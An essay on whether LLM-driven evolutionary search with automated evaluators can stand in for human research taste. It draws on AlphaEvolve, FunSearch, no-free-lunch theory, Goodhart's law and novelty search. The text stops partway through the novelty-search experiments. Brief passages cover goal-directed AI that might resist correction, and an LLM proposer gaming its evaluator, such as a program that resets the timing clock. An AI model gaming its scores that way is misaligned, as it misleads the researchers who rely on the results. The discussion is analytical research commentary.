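# Evolutionary search with automated evaluators as a substitute for research taste

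## Research taste and how a search driven by a score works

Evolutionary search methods keep a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of some of them, score the copies, and build the next round from those that did well. In recent systems, a large language model, which can rewrite software on request, makes the altered copies. An evaluator, which is a program that runs without human involvement, scores them. Searches of this kind have found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. Scientists usually credit such results in part to somebody's judgement about what was worth trying, and a search that tries thousands of things and keeps whatever scores well seems to need much less of that judgement. People disagree about how much less, and about whether such a search could pick research directions without any human or machine judging which ones are worth pursuing.

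That judgement is usually called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Researchers use these abilities for different decisions. A plant scientist with money for one project has to choose between studying drought and salty soil. This is problem choice, and it happens before any score exists. Suppose she picks drought and has greenhouse space for twenty more pots. She needs experimental taste, the ability to choose the next experiment on a fixed problem, to decide whether to test a new watering schedule or a new variety. If one tray then does far better than the rest, she has to interpret the result by working out whether she has found something or that tray was nearest the window. *TasteVal* holds the problem fixed and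 measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, so it doesn't measure problem choice.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve, with 26 circles

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind that evolves computer programs. One problem that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) gave it in *AlphaEvolve* was to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known total was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. The white paper doesn't include the prompt or starting program for that result, but several groups have since run similar open systems on the same problem and published their prompts and starting programs.

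Give circle i the centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the radius rᵢ. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) sets out the rules for the general case of N circles, and for 26 they come to this:

- every circle has a positive radius and stays inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ;
- no two circles overlap: (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for each of the 325 pairs;
- the score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆.

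The evaluator needs nothing else, and an ordinary computer can run through the list in a fraction of a second.

The user also supplies a starting program, which has to run but can be crude. For example, it could place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit the last one into a gap between four of them, where there is room for a radius of about 0.041. That packing is valid and scores 2.541. Comments in the code mark the part that the language model may rewrite, and the rest stays as the user wrote it.

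At the start of each cycle, the controller draws one program from the archive of earlier candidates as the parent and a few more as inspiration. It then builds a prompt from their code, their scores, instructions for proposing a change, and any background the user has added. That background can be substantial. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reprints the circle-packing prompt used with OpenEvolve, an open system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The prompt includes the hints that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns, that the edges of the square spoil perfect symmetry, and that circles of varied size can use space better. It also gives the number to beat, 2.635.

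The language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage copied exactly from the old code and a passage to replace it. For the grid program, the edit might replace the five-by-five layout with staggered rows of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5 circles, an arrangement that appears in a program printed in *Escher-Loop* (2026). A better edit would calculate the radii instead of guessing them. Once the centres are fixed, two circles don't overlap as long as rᵢ + rⱼ is no more than the distance between their centres. That condition is linear in the radii, so a standard method called linear programming finds the best radii exactly. An evolved program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries five starting layouts, moves the circles for up to 35,000 steps in each, and ends with a step of this kind. Novikov and colleagues used two language models, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to produce many suggestions and a stronger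 one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) to produce occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve then applies the edit, runs the new program and passes the output to the evaluator. A layout with overlapping circles fails, however large its total. When a full test takes a lot of computation, the user can set up a series of increasingly difficult tests so that weak candidates drop out early. Circle layouts take so little computation to check that every one can be tested in full.

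The new program goes into the archive with its score. Novikov and colleagues based their archive on two older ideas, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each kind, not just the best overall. Island models split the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Both keep some weaker but different programs, so the search does not spend all its time refining the first decent layout it found.

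The last step in each cycle is to pick the parents for the next one. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open system, run on the same 26 circles for 150 generations, and gives its selection rules in full. Under the simplest rule, a program ranked r-th by score becomes a parent with probability proportional to r^(−α), where the user sets α. With three programs and α = 1, the best has 6 chances in 11, the next has 3 and the last has 2. At α = 0 all three are equally likely, and as α grows the search turns into plain hill-climbing from the current best. Another rule multiplies a term for the score by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring a program already has, which shifts effort towards programs with few offspring.

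So far the evolved program has placed the circles itself, but for many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve search routines instead. Each routine received the best construction found so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls this "search mode". It explains that a language model is slow and expensive to call, while scoring a construction often takes very little compute, so one call that yields a good routine can lead to millions of trials.

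The user decides whether to evolve placements or search routines. Three prompts for the same puzzle, with the same score, point the language model towards quite different kinds of program. The OpenEvolve prompt requires an explicit placement of every circle and rules out iterative search. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) encourages search-based and multi-stage methods. The prompt in *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the optimisation routine as "critically important" and sets a time limit for each program.

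### FunSearch, the smaller predecessor

Google DeepMind had run much the same loop on a smaller scale two years earlier. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch and tried it on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points, no three on a line, in an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the legal point with the highest priority. Only the function that assigns priorities evolved, starting from a version that gave every point the same value. The evaluator returned the size of the finished set.

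A FunSearch prompt showed the language model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and then the header of a third version to complete. To select programs, FunSearch grouped those with identical results and chose each group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. The temperature T fell as an island's population grew and then jumped back up, so selection alternated between stricter and looser. Every four hours, FunSearch cleared the weaker half of its islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island. The published results used about a million samples from the language model.

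AlphaEvolve relaxed most of these limits. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. A FunSearch evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, but an AlphaEvolve evaluation can run for hours on many specialised chips because the system needs thousands of samples rather than millions. AlphaEvolve can also optimise several scores at once.

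The two systems also differ in what the language model contributes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought their model made little use of context and mainly supplied varied, working programs, with an occasional interesting idea. Larger models brought no benefit in their system, whereas AlphaEvolve does improve with better models. Some of the improvement that selection seems to produce in AlphaEvolve may therefore come from the language model's existing judgement about which changes are promising.

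Neither system works without a suitable score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues listed three conditions under which FunSearch does best: an efficient evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements and not just success or failure, and a part of the program that can be evolved in isolation. AlphaEvolve loosened the third condition. Novikov and colleagues still say its main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and they exclude tasks that require manual experiments from its scope.

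### Decisions inside and outside the loop

The circle puzzle is small enough to list every decision that goes into such a project.

| Decision | In the circle example | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Work on packing circles and not on something else | Before the loop: people |
| Formulation (the allowed candidates and the score) | 26 circles, a unit square, the sum of the radii; programs that place circles or programs that search for placements | Before the loop: people |
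| Evaluator | Code for the two rules and the total | Before the loop: people |
| Starting program | The five-by-five grid with one extra circle | Before the loop: people |
| Hints | Hexagonal patterns, edge effects, 2.635 as a known total | Before the loop: people, with machine-written additions in some systems |
| Selection rule | Chances by rank, with a chosen α | Before the loop: people |
| Parents for the next round | Whichever programs the draw picks | Inside the loop: the selection rule |
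| Change to try | Staggered rows in place of the grid | Inside the loop: the language model |
| Candidates to keep | Legal packings that score well or differ from the rest | Inside the loop: evaluator and archive |
| When to stop | After 150 generations, or once the score levels off | People, directly or by a rule set beforehand |
| What to do with the result | Publish it, explain it, pose a new problem | After the loop: people |

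Some of the decisions left to people are already being automated. AlphaEvolve can have the language model write part of its own instructions and evolve them alongside the programs. ShinkaEvolve periodically summarises what its successful programs have in common and adds recommendations to the prompt. Deciding when to stop is also easy to automate. A plateau detector analysed in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* would have halved the cost of the runs with almost no loss in quality. Choosing the problem, the formulation and the evaluator is harder to automate, because the loop can only compare things that have a score, and there is no score until somebody has made those three choices.

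The evidence suggests that the hints listed in the table are important. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. In one case, about small point sets in a finite geometry, they first ran it without hints and got mediocre constructions. They then ran it again, adding only that a construction of a certain smaller size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that size. This is a single before-and-after comparison, not a controlled trial, but a slight hint was followed by a large improvement. The OpenEvolve prompt for the circle problem includes a similar hint, that someone has already reached a total of 2.635. A later system that matches AlphaEvolve on this problem has had help that AlphaEvolve could not have had.

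The work people do after the loop can matter just as much. FunSearch's first success on a relative of the cap set problem raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They confirmed the symmetry and restricted FunSearch to sets that share it, a far smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four fifths of the total gain came after people had interpreted a result and changed the formulation. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, present this as an example of how people and the system can collaborate. It is also a fair example of people applying research taste to the output of a search.

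### Choosers, and two claims about replacing them

According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, mathematicians care about cap sets partly because the problem stands in for many others, and progress on upper bounds led immediately to results elsewhere in combinatorics. Someone who takes up cap sets for that reason is a goal-directed chooser, meaning a person or system that picks directions because of the results it expects them to lead to. A selection rule, by contrast, favours a program that scores 2.60 over one that scores 2.55 without estimating what either might turn into.

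The strong claim is that search can replace the chooser entirely, so even a process with no expectations about where its steps lead could make the choices in the top rows of the table as well as the middle ones. The weak claim is that search can replace the chooser once a problem has been formulated. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch bear directly only on the weak claim, because people formulated every problem before the loop began. Defending the strong claim requires a search that runs without a fixed objective. The best-known example is novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

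Even the weak claim is harder to test than it looks, because a search with no person choosing the next experiment can still involve research taste if the language model that writes the changes favors those that are likely to work. This problem is slight with FunSearch's small model and bare prompts, but much more serious with a strong model, a prompt full of expert hints and a few thousand samples. A good test would have to vary the selection and the language model separately.

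### Why the question matters for AI risk

Many people who worry about advanced AI worry most about systems that pursue broad goals over long periods, because such systems might have reason to gather resources or resist correction. AI research seems to need a system like this, since someone has to decide what is worth doing next and why. If bounded search can choose research directions, AI companies might automate AI research without building anything strongly goal-directed. If it can't, either people keep choosing the directions, which limits the pace, or the choice goes to the kind of system that people worry about.

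The fullest statement of the hopeful view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), predates all of these systems. It argues that people had modelled advanced AI too closely on a mind with desires, and that they should look at how AI systems are made. Research and development consists of tasks, and automating those tasks speeds up the making of further AI systems. Drexler expects a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job, including the development of new services. Improvements can then lead to further improvements across the whole collection, without a single self-improving agent at the centre. The collection can supply agents, but progress does not depend on them. Drexler also counts optimising a system for a bounded task as a bounded task itself, which is a good description of AlphaEvolve's work on circles.

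Drexler does not need the strong claim, however. In his account, concrete human goals guide the development of services, with help from models that predict what people would approve of. He lists task selection among the development tasks in a chapter on how people can guide them. He also argues that human guidance and monitoring can sit outside the central loop of AI research without slowing it down. This is close to the division in the table, with people at the top and bottom and machines in the middle, and it works as long as the human part does not slow the research.

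In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems which only compute answers for people to act on will lose out to systems that act for themselves. One of his two reasons is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a process, no improvement to the machine can make the whole process more than twice as fast, so the case for removing the human grows stronger as the machine improves. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. That is short compared with a traditional research project, but it would take up most of the total time if the search itself took minutes.

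Branwen's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its data, its experiments, how long to compute and how to set itself up will learn faster than one that takes these as given. In ordinary statistics, he notes, a trial that may stop early often needs only a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial needs. He adds a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools, since an agent can act as a tool when acting wouldn't help and do better when it would. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to make up for the early losses. Both assumptions may fail in research where experiments are slow and expensive.

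Branwen's notion of agency is also broader than goal-directed choice. His examples of useful actions include a neural network's choice of which part of its input to attend to, and the tuning of its own training settings. ShinkaEvolve already has agency in this sense, since it tracks which of several language models has recently produced the biggest improvements and uses that one more often, but it has no goal for where the research should go. Branwen makes a strong case that adaptive searches will beat rigid ones. This undermines Drexler's picture only if the advantage extends all the way up the table, so that a system that also chooses its own problems, based on what they lead to, beats one that gets its problems from people.

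## What theory says about searching with a score

Whether a search needs someone to guide its choices depends partly on how well its score can guide them. Mathematicians have answered part of this question without running any of the systems.

### No free lunch

The best-known result is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when one averages over every possible problem. A problem here is a function f that gives each of finitely many candidates one of finitely many scores. A search method looks at the candidates tested so far, with their scores, and picks an untested one. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tests, so computing time and repeated tests don't matter. Write d for the list of scores that a method has seen after m tests. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

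Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen, such as the best one so far, therefore has the same average for both methods.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. If you test A and it scores 1, four problems remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so you have no reason to try B before C. The same is true for any other result. The counting works the same way with more candidates and finer scores, so a search that moves towards high scores does no better, averaged over all possible problems, than one that moves towards low scores.

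This doesn't make searching useless. Testing a thousand candidates and keeping the best usually beats testing one, but a blind search that draws untested candidates at random gets that benefit too. The theorem concerns any advantage beyond it, for the same number of tests. Wolpert and Macready trace that advantage to a second formula,

P(d | m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f),

in which P(f) is the probability that problem f is the one at hand. The first factor describes the search method and the second describes the world, and performance depends on how well they match. Whatever AlphaEvolve gains over blind search on the 26 circles comes from a match of this kind, and selection did not create it. Some of it comes from a language model trained on human code and mathematics, and some from the hints in the prompt. Even the habit of building on good programs pays only because a small edit to a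 good program often gives another good one, which is a fact about programs and scores.

But the problems people meet aren't drawn uniformly from all possible functions, nearly all of which are patternless lists of scores. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that the no-free-lunch theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Circle packing doesn't, because similar layouts have similar totals and a shuffle would destroy that similarity. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, for functions of real numbers, the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and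 the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks suit that structure well.

Wolpert and Macready conceded from the start that real problems don't come from a uniform distribution. But they argued that structure justifies a search method only if somebody knows what the structure is and builds it into the method. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that if one averages over all possible distributions of problems, the methods again perform equally well. Anyone defending a particular search method therefore has to show what structure the world has and that the method exploits it, not just that the world has structure.

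In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) assumed only that some computer program generates the problem and that shorter programs are more likely, so a problem whose shortest description has K bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K). Under this assumption some methods beat others, but the advantage is small, and no computable method does much better than random search. They measured how many tests it takes to find the best candidate, so a researcher who would settle for a good one might fare better. Still, a general preference for simplicity seems to help much less than specific knowledge of a field.

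Wolpert extends this point to how scientists choose between methods. They compare how well each method predicts held-back data, but over all possible problems, choosing the method with the worst record wins just as often. Nobody should choose that way, but expecting past success to predict future success is one more assumption about the world. A system like ShinkaEvolve, which shifts work to whichever language model has recently done best, also relies on it.

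The theorem rules out selection alone as the explanation for AlphaEvolve's results. But none of this shows that the fit must come from a person with taste or any other goal-directed chooser, since training could supply it.

### How selection can replace insight

Given some fit, selection can do a great deal, and information theory can measure how much. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one candidate out of N gives at most log₂ N bits, because there are only N possible choices. The best of a thousand gives at most 10 bits and the best of a million at most 20. Two papers on picking the best of n answers from a language model, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), use a slightly tighter figure for how far this shifts the model's output. The figure is ln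 n − (n−1)/n in natural units, or 8.5 bits for a thousand answers.

FunSearch drew about a million samples, and picking the best of a million supplies only about twenty bits of information. A Python function of 10 to 20 lines involves far more than twenty yes-or-no decisions. If FunSearch had selected only once, nearly everything in the winning function would have come from the language model and the hand-written program around it. The loop can supply more information because it selects again in every round, and the bits add up.

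Suppose a program needs four changes, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of turning up when the language model tries for it. If the score rises after each change, the search can find the first in about 10 draws, keep it, and go on to the second, so all four take about 40 draws. If the score rises only when all four are present, the search has to get them in a single draw, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance and so takes about 10,000 draws. The total information is about 13.3 bits in both cases, but the number of draws doubles with every bit that has to be found at once, so finding 3.3 bits four times takes far fewer draws than finding 13.3 bits together. A score that rewarded the changes in pairs would fall in between, at about 200 draws. If the program needed ten changes, the search would take about 100 draws with a score that rewarded each change and about 10 billion with one that rewarded only the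 full set.

A search with no insight can therefore match an expert who would have seen all four changes at once, provided that the score rises with each change. That depends largely on the person who writes the evaluator. The sum of the radii rises with every slight improvement in a packing. If the evaluator reported only whether a packing beat 2.635, the problem would be the same, but a search from the crude grid would get no guidance until it succeeded.

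The stepwise route can also fail in a worse way, called deception, when steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution. Suppose the first needed change lowers the score unless the second comes with it. A search that keeps only the best candidates will discard the first change each time it appears. If the first change left the score the same, the halfway version would have an even chance of surviving.

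The circles are a mild example of deception. The five-by-five grid fills the square from wall to wall, so sliding one row sideways by half a space puts the centre of its last circle on the wall. That circle has to shrink to nothing, and the total falls by 0.1. A staggered layout scores higher than the grid only after the other rows and the radii have changed too. AlphaEvolve-style systems can get past the lower-scoring layouts in between because a language model trained on text about hexagonal packings can rewrite the whole layout in one edit. A varied archive also helps, and novelty search tries to avoid deception altogether by ignoring the objective. Both still depend on some candidate getting past the lower-scoring layouts.

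### What taste is worth at different prices

How much the number of tests matters depends on what each one costs. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 10,000 is good and a test always recognises it. The chance of finding at least one good proposal in n tests is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 tests. If somebody's research taste or a better language model made good proposals ten times as likely, about 3,000 tests would be enough for the same chance.

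| Cost of one test | One proposal in 10,000 is good | One in 1,000 is good | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds on one processor | 830 CPU hours | 83 CPU hours | 750 CPU hours |
| 40 GPU hours | 1.2 million GPU hours | 120,000 GPU hours | 1.08 million GPU hours |
| $1 million | $30 billion | $3 billion | $27 billion |

The first row could be a mathematical construction, the second a training run for a small AI model, and the third a modest clinical study. Taste cuts each bill tenfold, so it is worth more when the bill is larger. At 5 cents a CPU hour, the saving in the first row is less than $40, which is not worth an afternoon of an expert's time. At $2 a GPU hour, the saving in the second row is about $2 million, which would pay for a good deal of expert advice. In the third row, the saving is large enough to make almost any amount of advice worth buying.

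Of course, nobody runs 30,000 tests at $1 million each. A sponsor with $30 million can afford 30. Without taste, the chance that any of them succeeds is 0.3%. Tenfold taste raises it to 3%, and a hundredfold to 26%. When tests are this expensive, taste largely decides whether the project has any prospect of success. (Some of the tests of AI models' taste use a similar idea and express it as a multiplier on computing power.)

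The example also treats the search as all-or-nothing. If the 1 in 10,000 figure represents the four changes described above, and a study could detect each of them separately, the search would take 40 tests on average and cost $40 million. That saves far more than a tenfold improvement in proposals. A researcher who formulates the problem so that an expensive experiment can measure partial progress may contribute more than one who is good at guessing the answer.

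### Selecting on a noisy score

The discussion so far has assumed that good candidates score well and bad ones score badly. Most tests in science are less reliable, and choosing the candidate with the highest score makes the error worse. In an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler, reprinted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and this error comes from choosing the highest.

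Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, works out how much to discount a result. Let true quality Q vary with variance σ² around an average of zero, and let the score be P = Q + noise, where the noise has variance τ². If both follow a normal distribution, the best guess of quality from a score is

E[Q | P] = P · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A candidate that scores 4 points above the average then has an expected quality 2 points above the average, and noise accounts for the other 2 points. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of quality, the fraction drops to one tenth.

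Noise in the test makes a search much less effective. Among a thousand candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best is on average 3.2 above the mean. If the noise has the same standard deviation, the top-scoring candidate appears to be 4.6 above the mean but is actually 2.3 above it, and a perfect test could have found one as good among fewer than 60 candidates. With the larger noise, the top-scoring candidate appears to be more than 10 above the mean but is about 1.0 above it, and a perfect test would have found one as good among four candidates.

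Running each test four times and averaging the scores cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter and raises the fraction from one half to four fifths. The extra testing is trivial for a program that runs in seconds but a serious expense for a clinical study. The circle puzzle has no noise, because a packing has the same total every time, but scores for AI agents vary between runs. If a search never retests the members of its archive, it will keep those that scored well by luck and breed from them.

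If all the tests are equally noisy, the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, though it will usually turn out worse than its score suggests. This fails when some tests are noisier than others. Neyman imagines 2,000 health programmes of equal average quality, half of them tested with noise of 1 and half with noise of 3. Programmes from the noisier half fill the top of the list. If the searcher doesn't know which tests are noisy, a higher score can even be a sign of a worse programme. In one of Neyman's versions, where the noise levels themselves vary widely, the most encouraging score is about 2.8, and a score much above that is more likely to mean a bad test than a good programme. A selection rule that ranks by raw score would promote such a result, whereas a scientist with experimental taste would check the equipment.

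### Goodhart's law

Noise is the simplest way for a score to fail to reflect the goal behind it. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

The *regressional* variant is the effect of noise. Selecting for a score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal, which is unavoidable whenever the score is inexact. In the *extremal* variant, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range and fails beyond it. This may happen because the score is a simple rule fitted to ordinary cases, or because the conditions themselves change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An evaluator that times programs on small inputs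 could favour one that is very slow on large inputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this variant to optimising too hard, since typical candidates stay within the range where the score works.

Selection alone can produce both of these effects. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection in a footnote as a special case, in which each generation starts from the survivors of the last. This case matters a lot here because a search that selects for hundreds of rounds can get much further from anything its evaluator's author had in mind than a single pick from a million random programs, which can only find a program about as rare as one in a million. Accumulating bits over many rounds makes the stepwise search efficient, but it also takes the search to where the score is least trustworthy.

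The *causal* variant arises when someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't improve learning. A program would do the same if it reset the clock its evaluator used to time it. Gao and colleagues (2022) give a subtler case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

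In the *adversarial* variant, a second party with its own aims exploits the fact that somebody is selecting on the measure. Random mutation has no aims, but a capable language model that proposes the changes might have them if its training has taught it to pursue high scores by any route. Models have become much more capable since 2022, when Gao and colleagues left this variant out of their results because their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their findings might not hold once models became capable enough.

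How much harm the first variant does depends on how often the score makes very large errors. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, compare two cases, in both of which the score is the true value V plus an independent error X. If errors follow a normal distribution, a huge error is so rare that the easiest way to a very high total is a fairly good candidate with a fairly lucky error. Selecting harder keeps improving V. If large errors are much commoner than large true values, the easiest way to a very high total is an ordinary candidate with one enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both results. In the second case, under some technical conditions,

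E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so the hardest selection gives a candidate no better, on average, than one picked at random. When the error has light tails and V has no upper limit, the same expectation grows without bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If the errors are normal, their formula allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion before the score stops being informative. If the errors follow a power law, in which extreme values are fairly common, it allows selection only down to the top 14%. With power-law errors, safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and the top 1 in 10,000 requires 0.999999995. Beyond the limit, a higher score can go with a lower true value.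 They give citation counts as an example of a risky proxy for being a good scientist.

A software bug in an evaluator looks more like the second kind of error than the first. It leaves nearly every candidate's score unchanged but wrongly gives one an enormous score. Learned scores may be less prone to such errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two models trained to rate text and found mostly light tails, though they caution that future models may differ.

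All of these calculations assume that the error is independent of the true value, which a review published with Thomas and Kwa's essay disputes. The reviewer argues that people choose a measure because it works in familiar cases, and that when it fails, it fails across whole regions of unfamiliar ones. For example, a sensible expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still be fooled by one written to manipulate. Thomas and Kwa had already conceded part of this, since more ambitious plans are probably both more variable in value and harder to evaluate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence between error and value can make things much worse. If bad candidates have the most extreme errors, selecting harder can lower the true value without limit. Thomas and Kwa point out that dependence can also help, because a very good result may be easier to check than a mediocre one, as with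 a formal proof.

### What is easy to verify

The AI researcher Jason Wei has drawn an optimistic conclusion from much the same facts. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. He proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It has five conditions:

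- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at the same time;
- the check tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked, and don't just pass or fail.

The second and third conditions limit the time and computing that tests need, the fourth limits the effect of Goodhart's law, and the fifth lets the search improve step by step. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check and predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. He adds that a scientific search can be tailored to a single problem without harm. In ordinary machine learning, a model that fits only its training examples has failed, but somebody who wants the best packing of 26 circles doesn't care whether the method works for anything else.

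Wei also gives an example of an idea that is easy to propose but slow to test. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. If each trial lasted five years, a sponsor with unlimited money could test every variant in a generation at the same time, but would still have to wait five years before breeding the next generation. At that rate, the 150 generations that ShinkaEvolve ran on the circle-packing problem would take 750 years.

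There are two ways to shorten the wait. One is to score the diets on something that shows up sooner, such as weight or cholesterol after six weeks. This makes the search fast again but brings back Goodhart's law. The correlations that El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out are a guide to how hard one can select on an early sign before it stops being worth following. Somebody also has to decide which early sign to trust, and that is a judgement about what results mean. The other way, which Wei recommends, is to prepare something in advance that makes checking easier, such as an answer key for an exam or test cases for a program. This works well where people already know what a right answer must satisfy, but for a new line of research, finding that out may be most of the research.

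According to a note at the head of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, AI will probably take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons. The diet is merely expensive to verify, since there is a fact about whether it works, and enough money and patience would uncover it. Often there is no such fact about whether a problem is a good choice. Whether cap sets were worth studying depends on what other mathematicians later did with the results and on how much one values those uses, so Wei's first condition can fail along with the second. A fast evaluator does not help with this. Li (2026) notes in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that a program that passes its tests has met the stated constraints, but that this alone supports no broader scientific claim.

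One could run an imperfect test of a system's judgment by showing it the open problems of 1990, asking which were worth pursuing, and comparing its choices with what happened. A language model trained on later writing already knows the outcomes of many of those problems, and the problems nobody took up have no recorded outcome.

Wei's law is about training, however, so the argument from slow feedback has a gap. A model could in principle learn judgement on thousands of problems that take seconds to check and then apply it to research that takes decades, much as human scientists learn on exercises and short projects before taking on long ones. Wei instead expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify than at the rest.

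## Experiments with search that has no objective

AlphaEvolve and similar systems all need a score that measures progress, and such a score can mislead the search. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which avoids that problem by rewarding difference instead. If that worked everywhere, a search could explore research directions without anyone judging which are promising. In the experiments, it works well in small, enclosed worlds, where people have chosen what counts as different.

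### How novelty search works

The experimenter first picks a set of measurements that describe what a candidate does, and these make up the behaviour space. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used just two numbers, the coordinates of the place where the robot ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from the k candidates most like it:

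ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ).

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x in behaviour space, among the current population and an archive of past candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they appeared. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a threshold that rises when too many candidates enter the archive and falls when too few do.

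Suppose k is 2 and dist is the squared distance on the floor of the maze. A robot that stops 3 units from its nearest neighbour and 4 units from the next has a novelty of (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. A robot that stops in a corner, 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 1, even if the corner is right beside the exit. The most novel robots become parents, and the rest of the cycle is ordinary evolution. As the archive fills up, robots that stop in familiar places score lower, so selection favours robots that reach new ones.

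Lehman and Stanley argue that searching without an objective is faster than trying everything, because there are endlessly many possible control programs but far fewer things a robot can do. All the programs that drive the robot into the same corner count as one behaviour, so the search can cover the behaviours without testing every program.

### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot had six sensors for the distance to the walls and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into movement, and an algorithm called NEAT evolved the network, starting simple and gradually adding connections. In the objective-based runs, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to pass through places that scored much worse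 to reach it. The novelty runs used the same algorithm with the same settings and changed only the reward. A third set of runs picked parents at random.

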